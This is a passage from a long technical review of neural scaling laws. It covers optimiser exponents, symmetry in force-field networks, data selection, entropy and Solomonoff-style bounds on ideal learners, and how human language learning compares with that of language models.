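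The evidence on Muon is harder to interpret. Ramani and Jain cite one study in which Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the compute, and another in which its speedup shrank from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Two groups have fitted Chinchilla's formula separately to each optimiser's results. The last column of the table combines the exponents from each fit into a single exponent for compute.

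| Source of the fit | Optimiser | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Floor (nats) | Implied compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 | 0.100 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 | 0.098 |
| Volkova and colleagues | AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| Volkova and colleagues | Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.16 |

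Muon has the higher parameter exponent in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), but AdamW has the higher one in the other pair of fits. The 2025 fits predict that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. At that size and 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses are 2.573 nats for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit, so the two are effectively tied.

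Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, explain why such fits disagree. They trained more than 250 models with five optimisers, then refitted each formula with one run left out at a time. The coefficient and the exponent shifted together while the predicted losses hardly changed, because over a small range of sizes, raising both gives nearly the same curve as lowering both. They recommend taking the exponents from AdamW and fitting only two numbers for every other optimiser, the factors by which it multiplies the effective parameters and the effective data. These fits were much more stable, but they can't show that the exponents are equal because the method assumes that they are.

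*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compared AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and allowed their exponents to differ. The exponent for the whole loss was about 0.05 with all three. The improvement was almost entirely in the coefficient.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) studies softmax learning peaked distributions, the setting behind Liu and Gore's exponent of one third for training time. With SGD the loss follows a single power law. With Adam it has two parts that fall at different rates, one from how widely the scores spread and one from whether the weights point in the right direction. The loss curves therefore have different shapes, but with the best learning rate for each amount of data, both optimisers have the same data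 exponent of one third.

### Building symmetry into the network

The largest documented change in exponents comes from chemistry. A neural force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, replacing a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this rule from examples, while an equivariant network is built so that its predictions always follow it.

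In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. One had no built-in symmetry, and the other three represented geometry in increasingly rich ways.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
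| Unconstrained | learned from examples | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 132 times |
| EGNN | built in, using vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | built in, using higher-order tensors | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 6 times |

The fitted floor was close to zero for all four, so here halving the loss halves the whole error. Equivariant networks often use GPUs less efficiently, but the slopes had the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in GPU-hours. On the fitted curves, eSEN is worse than GemNet-OC at $10^{15}$ FLOP and overtakes it at about $10^{16}$, so someone choosing between them from a very small test would have picked the wrong network.

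These networks differ in more than symmetry, so it is hard to be sure what caused the steeper slopes. The best evidence comes from changing a single architecture, eSEN. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it more detailed geometric representations and left the rest of the design unchanged, its compute exponent rose again.

They also tried to teach the unconstrained network symmetry by training it on five randomly rotated copies of every molecule in addition to the original. The data exponent rose slightly, the parameter exponent fell, and the compute exponent did not change. The network needed more compute to reach the same loss, because each step processed six molecules instead of one. In a separate test with 1 percent of the data and 100 passes over it, rotated copies prevented overfitting and kept the unconstrained network on its usual curve, with an exponent of 0.14, so they were about as good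 as fresh molecules but no better.

The theory that the dimension of the data sets the exponent does not easily explain an effect this large. A molecule in this dataset has about 27 atoms on average, so 81 numbers describe its shape and position. Rotations account for only three. Removing three dimensions out of 81 should raise an exponent by about 4 percent, but the data exponent more than doubled. The molecules may occupy far fewer than 81 dimensions, which would make the predicted effect larger, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh doubt that dimension is the whole explanation.

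Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite a partly conflicting result on another geometric task. In that 2025 study, Brehmer and colleagues found a higher parameter exponent for networks without built-in symmetry. Those networks also matched equivariant ones when given rotated training examples and enough compute. Both results can be right because the tasks differ, but together they make it unsafe to assume that symmetry always steepens the curve. Neither result refutes Liu and Gore, because a force field predicts energies and forces and has no softmax over a vocabulary.

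### Choosing the examples

Random examples become less useful as a learner improves, because most of them repeat what it already knows. Suppose a learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, and each example is a random number labelled as above or below it. Only the nearest example on either side matters. After 20 random examples, the gap between those two is about 0.1 wide, and it shrinks as a power law, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If each new example instead lies in the middle of the remaining gap, it halves the gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially and 20 examples narrow it to a millionth.

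Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues applied this idea to whole datasets in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They analysed a simple classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, and showed that discarding the right examples can make its error fall exponentially with the number kept. It is best to keep the hard examples, near the boundary, when data is plentiful, and the easy ones when it is scarce. They then trained image classifiers on pruned datasets and found that error also fell faster than a power law.

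This depends on ranking the examples well. Identifying those near the boundary requires already knowing roughly where the boundary is. In the theory, an imperfect ranking beats the power law only for a while, and then the curve becomes a power law again. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking the images in ImageNet, a large standard collection. Most worked poorly at that scale, and the best needed a lot of computation and a label for every image.

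Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, proved that one can shrink a dataset without knowing the right answers. The training loss is a sum over examples, so their order makes no difference. In a very large dataset some examples lie close together, and a few of them, with suitable weights, can stand in for their neighbours. The method picks weights that preserve the cluster's moments up to some order $k$. These are its average, the averages of its squares and products, and so on. If $m$ numbers describe each example, no more than

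$$\binom{m+k}{k}$$

examples need to remain in a cluster.

Now suppose the loss falls as $d^{-\alpha}$ with $d$ examples, and that one can compress these to $n = d^{\sigma}$ with almost no change in the trained model. In terms of the examples kept, the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha/\sigma}$. Compressing to the square root therefore doubles the exponent. The theory allows compression all the way to about $(\log d)^m$ examples, and the reducible loss then becomes

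$$\exp\left(-c\,n^{1/m}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, which is a stretched exponential. Wang and colleagues tested the milder version on a small network learning a function of two variables. They compressed $d$ examples to $16\sqrt{d}$, and the exponent roughly doubled.

The method gets much harder to use as the dimension $m$ of the examples grows. With $k = 6$, as in that test, the number of examples that might have to remain in each cluster is 84 for $m = 3$ and 8,008 for $m = 10$. For $m = 768$, the width of a small language model, it is about $3 \times 10^{14}$, so no text dataset is large enough for the method to remove anything. Wang and colleagues point to estimates that language has an effective dimension of only about 10. They say their algorithm is too slow and uses too much memory in high dimensions, and they haven't tried it on language.

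In both of these approaches, the better exponent is measured against only the examples kept. Someone still has to collect the full dataset and work out what to discard. In the cutoff example, a pool needs about a million random numbers before any is likely to lie within a millionth of the cutoff. The error still falls as a power law in the size of the pool, but training on it takes less compute. A learner that can request or create specific examples doesn't need the pool.

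### Would the same methods work on text?

The networks and datasets with better exponents all used information that models learn slowly from random examples. Equivariant networks have the geometry of space built in, and a good pruning rule already includes an approximate solution to the task. Improving the exponent for text in the same way would require knowing something equally general about language and having a way to build it in.

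Nobody has found a symmetry of language as exact as rotation is for molecules. Perhaps the closest is that a phrase usually means the same thing wherever it occurs in a document. Rotary position encoding partly builds this in by making attention depend on the distance between tokens, but it was among the four changes that separate the modern transformer from the retro one, and together they hardly changed the exponent. A better candidate for an assumption that raises the exponent is the one built into attention itself, that any earlier token might matter, since the transformer is the only architecture with good evidence of a higher exponent on text. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's failed attempt to teach symmetry through extra examples suggests that such assumptions may need to be in the architecture to raise the exponent.

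Selecting examples might help with text, but probably less than it does for a classifier with a simple boundary. Hutter's learner memorises independent facts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the best possible selection keeps one example of every fact. Among $D$ random examples there are about $D^{1/z}$ different facts. Measured against the number of examples kept, the exponent therefore rises from $(z-1)/z$ to $z-1$, or from 1/3 to 1/2 at $z = 1.5$. This saves a lot of training, but no choice of examples can turn the power law into an exponential, because learning one independent fact never helps with another. Language also has rules that cover many cases at once, and for those a few well-chosen examples could do much better.

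Developers already select text heavily. GPT-2's training data in 2019 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets start from scrapes of the whole web and use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the best such dataset was about ten times as compute-efficient as older ones, while most older ones were within a factor of three of each other. Epoch AI suspects that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

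These gains are large, but they were measured over a narrow range of compute, and in the filtering study that Forethought cites, filtering hurt performance once compute was high enough. Permanently discarding pages also removes any information found only in them. A small model lacks the capacity to learn that information anyway, but a large one could have learned it.

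## What limits bind every possible learner?

In the force-field experiments, networks with built-in symmetry had much steeper slopes than the unconstrained network, so the unconstrained network's slope was not a limit on learning about molecules. The slopes measured for transformers may not be limits on learning from text either. A limit that holds for every learner has to come from the data source rather than the learner's design.

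### The entropy of the source

The entropy of the data is the clearest limit on every possible learner, because no predictor can have an average loss below it. A predictor can have a lower loss on one short text, but only by luck. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), more parameters and data reduce only the part of the loss above the entropy.

The entropy of text depends on the context and prior knowledge available to the predictor. Earlier text makes later text easier to predict, so the entropy per character falls as the context gets longer. Prior knowledge also lowers it. Someone who knows a novel by heart can predict almost every word of its last chapter, while a new reader would get many wrong.

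In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text from the preceding ones. Their uncertainty fell as they saw more context, up to about 100 letters, and he estimated that it would level off between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the experiment with language models. On web text the loss kept falling out to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, while on poems it seemed to level off. A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, so such results can't show how far below the loss the entropy lies.

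Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 nats per token is about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character if a token is four or five characters long. That is at or just below the bottom of Shannon's range, but the fitted floor depends on the formula used, so it isn't a measurement of entropy. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same runs on program code. Chinchilla's formula gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer law gave one near zero.

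*Scaling Laws for Code* also argues for the lower value. In a finite dataset, a long enough context occurs only once, so it determines what comes next. This is true of the dataset itself, but new code by the same programmers would still be partly unpredictable.

### A finite total for an ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction shows how quickly the loss of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could fall to the entropy. The learner considers every probability distribution over sequences that a computer program can calculate. It gives each distribution $\nu$ a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, and predicts with the weighted average. Distributions that predict badly lose weight as the data come in.

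*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains why this works so well. Suppose the true source is $\mu$. The average, $M$, includes $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the probability that $M$ gives to any text $x$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. On average, then, the left-hand side is the learner's total excess loss, which means its loss above that of a predictor that knows $\mu$, added up over every token. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the length of the text. If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, an ideal learner loses at most about 1,000 bits to ignorance, however much it reads. (Solomonoff's own bound, which he proved 14 years after proposing the theory according to *New Error Bounds for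 Solomonoff Prediction*, was for squared errors in the probabilities.)

The bound allows losses to occur early or late. If a source behaves simply for a long time and then becomes complicated, the learner will make most of its mistakes late. But what the learner has already seen reduces what it still has to learn. The *Treatise* gives the example of an image that takes a million bits to describe and then repeats forever. After one copy, an ideal learner has almost nothing left to learn.

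The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Between ordinary languages, it differs by at most the length of a translator, which is tiny compared with the gigabytes discussed below. A contrived language with an encyclopedia built in would make programs for human text much shorter, but the encyclopedia is again prior knowledge, and the bound counts only what the learner doesn't start with.

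### Adding up Chinchilla's data penalty

Chinchilla's data penalty is $B/D^{\beta}$, with $\beta = 0.28$. Its sum over the first $D$ tokens is approximately

$$\sum_{t=1}^{D}\frac{B}{t^{\beta}} \approx \frac{B}{1-\beta}\,D^{1-\beta},$$

which grows without limit as $D$ grows. The same is true for any exponent up to 1. A learner whose reducible loss falls as $D^{-0.28}$ forever therefore can't be ideal on a source with a finite program.

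By this reference's rough calculation from the published constants, the excess adds up to about $3 \times 10^{11}$ nats over the 1.4 trillion tokens Chinchilla was trained on, an average of 0.23 nats per token. That is about 57 gigabytes, or about 1 percent of the roughly 6 terabytes the text takes up.

The calculation treats the fitted penalty after $D$ tokens as the excess loss on the next token, as if someone retrained a very large model at every dataset length. The formula gives absurd values for the first few tokens (411 nats for the very first), but this has little effect because the first hundred million tokens add only a thousandth of the total. The choice of constants matters more, and the refitted ones give a total of about 30 gigabytes. If the true entropy is 0.1 nats below the fitted floor, the total rises by 25 gigabytes.

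Whether 57 gigabytes is a lot depends on the length of the shortest program for human text, which nobody knows. The program would have to include grammar, style and every fact that recurs across texts. The table shows the consequences of several possible lengths.

| Shortest program for the source | Most that an ideal learner could lose per token, averaged over 1.4 trillion tokens | Tokens before Chinchilla's total exceeds the bound |
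|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 0.004 nats | 5 billion |
| 10 gigabytes | 0.04 nats | 120 billion |
| 100 gigabytes | 0.4 nats | 3 trillion |
| 1 terabyte | 4 nats | 74 trillion |

If the learnable content of text is only 1 gigabyte, at least 98 percent of Chinchilla's data penalty comes from present methods, and a better learner could avoid it. If the content is a terabyte, the bound is too loose to show that Chinchilla's curve is inefficient at all. (An ideal learner might still do better, since the bound is only the most that it could lose.)

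### Does a steady power law mean endless content?

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) reasons in the opposite direction, from scaling laws to the source of the data. It argues that scaling laws would plateau if the source had bounded complexity. Since they haven't, it concludes that the source must be complex enough to count as unbounded.

The argument works only if the learners are close to ideal, because a slow learner can produce a power law even on a simple source. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks over a network whose 53,000 links can be listed in about 70 kilobytes, yet the loss fell as a power law with a data exponent of 0.75. A learner that knew how the walks worked could record each link when it first appeared, and it would have seen nearly all of them within about a million steps.

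Even an ideal learner can follow a power law, though, if the source keeps revealing new structure. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, made this precise with a quantity that they call predictive information, which is the number of bits that the past of a sequence provides about its future. The entropy of a sequence of $N$ items is

$$S(N) = S_0N + S_1(N).$$

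The first term is the randomness that every new item adds, however much one has learned. The second term, $S_1$, is the predictive information, which grows more slowly than $N$. If a learner has used all of its data perfectly, its excess loss on the next item equals the amount by which that item increases $S_1$. The ideal learning curve is therefore the derivative of the predictive information.

| Predictive information in $N$ items | Ideal excess loss on the next item | Example |
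|---|---|---|
| stays finite | small enough to have a finite sum | a repeating pattern |
| grows as $\frac{k}{2}\ln N$ | $k/(2N)$ | a formula with $k$ unknown constants |
| grows as $N^{b}$, with $b$ below 1 | proportional to $N^{-(1-b)}$ | a smooth curve of unknown shape |

Bialek and colleagues illustrated the three cases with simulated sequences of a billion binary digits. When only neighbouring digits influenced each other and the strength of that influence was fixed, the predictive information was constant. When the strength changed at random every 400,000 digits, a learner had one number to estimate, and the predictive information grew logarithmically. In the last sequence, digits influenced each other at all distances, with many different strengths. A learner could detect weaker influences in longer stretches of data, and the predictive information grew as a power law.

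Learning a smooth curve is similar. Suppose a learner must estimate how often different values of some quantity occur, and knows only that the frequencies change smoothly. This is much like drawing a histogram whose bars get narrower as data accumulate. Bialek and colleagues calculate that $N$ examples support about $\sqrt{N}$ bars. There is always finer detail to learn, and the ideal excess loss falls as $N^{-1/2}$. Better methods can lower a wasteful learner's coefficient, but no learner can have a higher exponent.

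Chinchilla's data exponent would be the best any learner could achieve if the predictive information in text grew as $D^{0.72}$. The 57 gigabytes would then be knowledge that no learner could get without reading the text.

### Hilberg's conjecture about language

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Shannon's results and disagreed that the entropy per character levels off. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) describes the evidence as about a dozen points on a fairly straight line. From these Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of a block of $n$ characters grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The entropy per character would then fall towards zero as the context grew, so a reader with unlimited context could predict almost every next character.

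Learning curves depend on a weaker form of the conjecture, which *L²M* (2025) separates from the original. In this form, the entropy may also include a term proportional to $n$, so the text never becomes fully predictable. That term cancels when one calculates how much a block of text reveals about the next block, and this shared information still grows as a power of the length, $n^{b}$. According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), the shared information grows only logarithmically for a source with a fixed number of parameters, so no such source could produce text with this property.

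Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proved that power-law growth limits how steep a scaling law can be. If new text keeps supplying information at the rate the conjecture implies, the data exponent is at most $1-b$ and the parameter exponent at most $(1-b)/b$. The proof assumes no particular architecture or optimiser, but it treats model size as the amount of information the model stores, which the number of parameters measures only loosely.

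His simplest example is the Santa Fe process, in which every token consists of a number and a bit. A coin toss sets the bit for each number, and the bit stays the same whenever that number comes up again. The numbers are like the facts that Hutter's learner memorised. A learner can do no better than remember every bit it has seen, because nothing in the past helps it guess the bit for a new number. If the frequencies of the numbers follow Zipf's law with $z = 1.5$, every possible learner has a data exponent of at most 1/3.

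This power law is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, even though a short program can toss coins and remember the results. The two results measure excess loss against different baselines. Solomonoff's learner does almost as well as someone who knows the program but has to wait for each bit to appear, and that person's loss also falls as a power law. If the bits are instead treated as a fixed part of the source, the program has to list infinitely many of them, and the bound is infinite. With a long but finite list, the power law would last until the learner had seen nearly everything on it.

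### How fast does the information in text grow?

Measurements of $b$ disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from the tools used. Early estimates relied on file-compression programs, because two passages that compress better together than separately share information. Lempel–Ziv compression, which is used in many common file formats, gave very high values. But *Hilberg Exponents* reports that Lempel–Ziv compression also shows roughly power-law growth for sources with a fixed number of parameters, where the true growth is logarithmic. A different code distinguished these sources from language and still showed power-law growth for language.

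Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used four open language models with up to 70 billion parameters to score passages from 500 long books and 500 long scientific documents. They scored each passage with and without the equally long passage before it. The difference between the scores grew as a power law over three orders of magnitude, without levelling off. Shuffling chunks of the earlier text, while leaving the nearest chunk in place, reduced the benefit, so the models were using the order of distant text as well as its vocabulary.

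| Method | Growth exponent $b$ | Steepest possible data exponent, $1-b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hilberg, from Shannon's guessing game | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lempel–Ziv compression | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Compression by partial matching, many languages | about 0.8 | about 0.2 |
| *L²M*, language models | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| Lufkin and colleagues, books | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Lufkin and colleagues, scientific documents | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.44 |

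Chinchilla's data exponent is 0.28 as published and 0.37 in the refit. If $b$ were 0.8, language models would already exceed the limit, so that estimate is probably too high for the text they train on. The newest estimates of $b$ would put the limit at about 0.34 to 0.44. The similarity between this range and the fitted exponents does not by itself show that language models already learn from data with nearly the best possible exponent.

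The two exponents describe different kinds of learning, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Lufkin and colleagues measured how much the earlier part of a book helps a model that already knows the language, for instance by introducing the characters. Chinchilla's exponent describes how much a model gains from reading trillions of tokens of other documents. The longest passages in the measurements were less than a millionth as long as Chinchilla's training text, and the growth could be faster or slower at that scale. The scores are also only a proxy for the true shared information, which could be higher or lower.

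The pattern differs for program code and for proofs in the formal language Lean. The benefit of doubling the context stayed flat or rose slightly before it fell, and Lufkin and colleagues did not fit a power law to either.

There is some direct evidence that the statistics of text set the slope for ordinary networks. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted data exponents from how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance and how quickly the entropy of the next token falls with context. In their account, a model needs more data to detect and use distant correlations because they are weak. The predictions closely matched small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. Scheibner and colleagues saw a similar order of learning in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which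 improved quickly at short contexts and much more slowly at long ones. But these results don't establish a limit on other learners, because a learner that grasped the rule behind a distant correlation might need fewer examples than it takes to detect the correlation statistically.

### Worst cases over a class of problems

Statistics has its own power laws that can look like universal limits. Suppose a learner has to estimate an unknown function of $d$ variables from $n$ noisy examples, and knows only that the function is smooth enough to have $s$ well-behaved derivatives. By a standard result, the best squared error that any method can guarantee falls as

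$$n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}.$$

With $s = 2$, the exponent is 0.8 for one variable and 0.25 for twelve. This is a minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee for every function in the class.

The functions learned in practice may be much easier. If only two of the twelve variables matter, and the learner can identify them, the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.67. If the function is a straight line, it rises to 1. Each of these improvements comes from a stronger assumption about the problem, as did the improvement from built-in symmetry for molecules. A match with a measured slope is also weak evidence for any particular smoothness and number of variables, because Chinchilla's 0.28 fits $s = 2$ with about 10 variables and $s = 4$ with about 21 equally well.

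Worst-case error can fall slowly even when the error on each individual problem falls exponentially. Suppose a learner has to pick the right rule from a million candidates, and every wrong rule fails on at least 1 percent of examples. The chance that any wrong rule fits all $n$ examples is at most $10^6 \times 0.99^n$, which falls exponentially, to 0.2 percent after 2,000 examples and less than one in a hundred billion after 4,000. But someone who chooses the problem after learning $n$ can pick one where a wrong rule fails on only about one example in $n$, so the learner may well not have seen it fail. The worst-case error then falls only as $1/n$, because each sample size has a different worst case.

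Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, removed this effect by fixing the problem first and then letting the data grow. They studied yes-or-no classification without noise. Apart from trivial cases, they proved that for any class of possible rules, the best rate that a learner can achieve on every problem in the class is one of three:

- exponential, as with any finite list of rules;
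- proportional to $1/n$, as when the learner has to find a cutoff on a line;
- arbitrarily slow, as when the rule could be almost anything.

In the arbitrarily slow case, a learner's error still approaches zero, but no rate can be guaranteed. Particular problems in this case can have learning curves such as $n^{-0.28}$. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extended the result to any fixed number of labels. The result doesn't apply directly to language models, because the next token is often uncertain even for an ideal predictor, but it does show that the best possible rate of learning depends on what the learner may assume.

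### Learners with limited computing power

Solomonoff's learner can't be built, because no program can calculate its predictions exactly. Doing so requires knowing what every possible program eventually outputs. A program can approximate the predictions from below, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

No computable predictor works on every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, a program barely longer than the predictor can run it and output the opposite of each guess, so the predictor is always wrong. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows more generally that some computable predictors can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but they have to be about that complex themselves. A short algorithm therefore can't predict every computable sequence well, even with unlimited data and time.

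Running time is a much tighter constraint. The $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations used to train Chinchilla wouldn't be enough to run every 80-bit program for even one step. A learner with a realistic compute budget therefore has to find good explanations without searching through them all, and Solomonoff's bound gives no information about how well it can do that.

The gap between an ideal learner and a practical one can be as wide as the gap between near-perfect prediction and guessing. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that look random. An ideal learner's total loss on the string would be at most the length of the program and seed, perhaps a few thousand bits, and it would then predict every digit. If the generator is secure, a learner with limited computing power will never do better than guessing. *From Entropy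 to Epiplexity* (2026) uses such cases to argue that the classical measures of information are wrong for real learners, because those measures assume unlimited computation. It proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. Ordinary text also contains material that is predictable only in principle, such as encrypted messages and the results of long calculations, so the lowest loss a practical learner can reach is probably above the entropy.

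Training a network on many kinds of sequence pushes it towards an ideal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) builds on earlier work showing that a network which minimises its loss over many sources approaches the weighted average of those sources, as Solomonoff's learner would. A small approximation error stays small on average, but it can make predictions much worse on sources that had little weight in the training mixture. The theorem covers prediction accuracy, but not how much computation a given accuracy requires.

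The theories of ideal learning curves have the same gap. Bialek and colleagues leave out the effort of finding a good model, though they note that it may grow with the amount of data. Dębowski includes a limit on compute in his proof, but he represents it by how unpredictable the trained model is given its data, and acknowledges that running time would be the proper measure. He says that nobody seems to have derived a scaling law for compute from the statistics of language. The maximum learning efficiency for a fixed compute budget is therefore unknown, and so is the exponent with which the best possible loss would fall as the budget grows.

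## How much more could be learned from the same data?

Nobody has derived the best exponent that a learner with a fixed compute budget could reach. But if any learner gets more out of the same data than a standard language model does, the standard curve isn't the limit. People appear to do so, as do some language models that researchers trained on small amounts of text using a lot of compute. These models are much easier to measure than people.

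### Counting a person's words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates how much language people take in. Children in talkative surroundings hear about a million words a month, and those in quiet surroundings hear about a tenth of that. A keen reader adds perhaps 10 million words a year.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
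| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million |
| Twenty-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15 trillion |

Frank estimated that language models learn from three to five orders of magnitude more words than people do, and the gap has widened since. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel counts about 200 million tokens for a person from birth to adulthood and tens to hundreds of trillions for the newest models, a ratio of roughly 50,000 to a million.

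People may be no better than models on loss. Shannon's guessing game put the entropy of English, given the previous 100 letters, between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Chinchilla's formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats per token for a model of Chinchilla's size and training, or roughly 0.56 to 0.70 bits per character. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough. But a person might never match Chinchilla's loss on web text, however much they read, in which case the human advantage has to be in skills.

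The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests what models can learn from a human-scale amount of text. Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Entrants may train on the text up to ten times and use as much compute as they like (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

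*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compared four models on the 100-million-word track. They scored 74 to 78 percent on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair and 52 to 55 percent on a test of basic world knowledge. Guessing gives 50 percent on both. Three of the four did worse than chance at keeping track of objects as a story changes. With current methods, then, models learn a fair amount of grammar from 100 million words but very little about the world. The grammar is also incomplete. The review *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that the best early entries couldn't produce and understand basic questions, which children manage by the age of two.

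### Is the comparison fair?

Children take in far more data than the words they hear. In an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That is about 115 terabytes, roughly as much as all the text a large model trains on.

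Raw bytes exaggerate how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. In the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory data, so most of those 115 terabytes can't be necessary. But blind people still hear, touch and move, so this doesn't mean that words alone would be enough.

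Researchers at Meta, Stanford and elsewhere built a test based on a thousand hours of video from cameras on the heads of babies and toddlers. The best current models also fell short of expectations on this untidy footage, according to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*.

Children also choose much of what they learn from. Caroline Rowland and colleagues argue that pointing, crawling and babbling keep creating new chances to learn (Technology Networks, *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*). This could in principle greatly reduce the data they need, since a learner that picks its own examples can find a cutoff exponentially faster than one that takes random examples. Rowland's team offers a framework but doesn't estimate how much data children save this way. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* adds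 that word counts leave out the language children generate themselves.

Evolution also gives humans something to start with. Patel replies that the human genome is only 3 gigabytes (nearer 0.8 at two bits per base pair), while the parameters of the largest models take up terabytes. So evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network in the genome.

But useful starting knowledge can be tiny. The rule that forces rotate with a molecule takes very little code, and the networks with that rule built in had much steeper slopes. The Swaddle's *Kids' Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* reports Steven Piantadosi's estimate that a person has to learn about 1.5 megabytes of information to master a native language. The genome could hold 500 times that much. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a 2021 study in which a program given general human assumptions about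 objects, physics and goals learned simple video games from nearly as little experience as people need.

A person also knows far less than a model does. Models learn dozens of languages and thousands of specialities, and if rare facts account for most of the later progress, much of their training text covers things that no single person knows. The ratio of model to human data may therefore be much smaller for any one skill than for all text. Narrowing the range of material doesn't remove the gap, since the BabyLM models were trained on only about as many words as a child encounters and still learned little about the world.

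Language models look most efficient at learning relative to people if the comparison begins after training. An adult who learns a board game in an evening has decades of learning behind them, and a trained language model can also learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Patel objects that laboratories still need hundreds of experts to teach a trained model each new professional skill, and that the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. Learning from a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so lasting skills still require this intensive training.

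In driving, the gap between human and machine learning depends heavily on when we start counting the person's experience. Florida requires 50 hours of supervised practice, and Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. At 30 miles an hour, that is 130,000 times as much driving. But it is only about 70 times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake, not counting Waymo's billions of simulated miles. Byrnes replies that life experience doesn't account for the difference, because no existing general-purpose algorithm could take in 18 years of videos, games and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

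### Would a brain-sized model close the gap?

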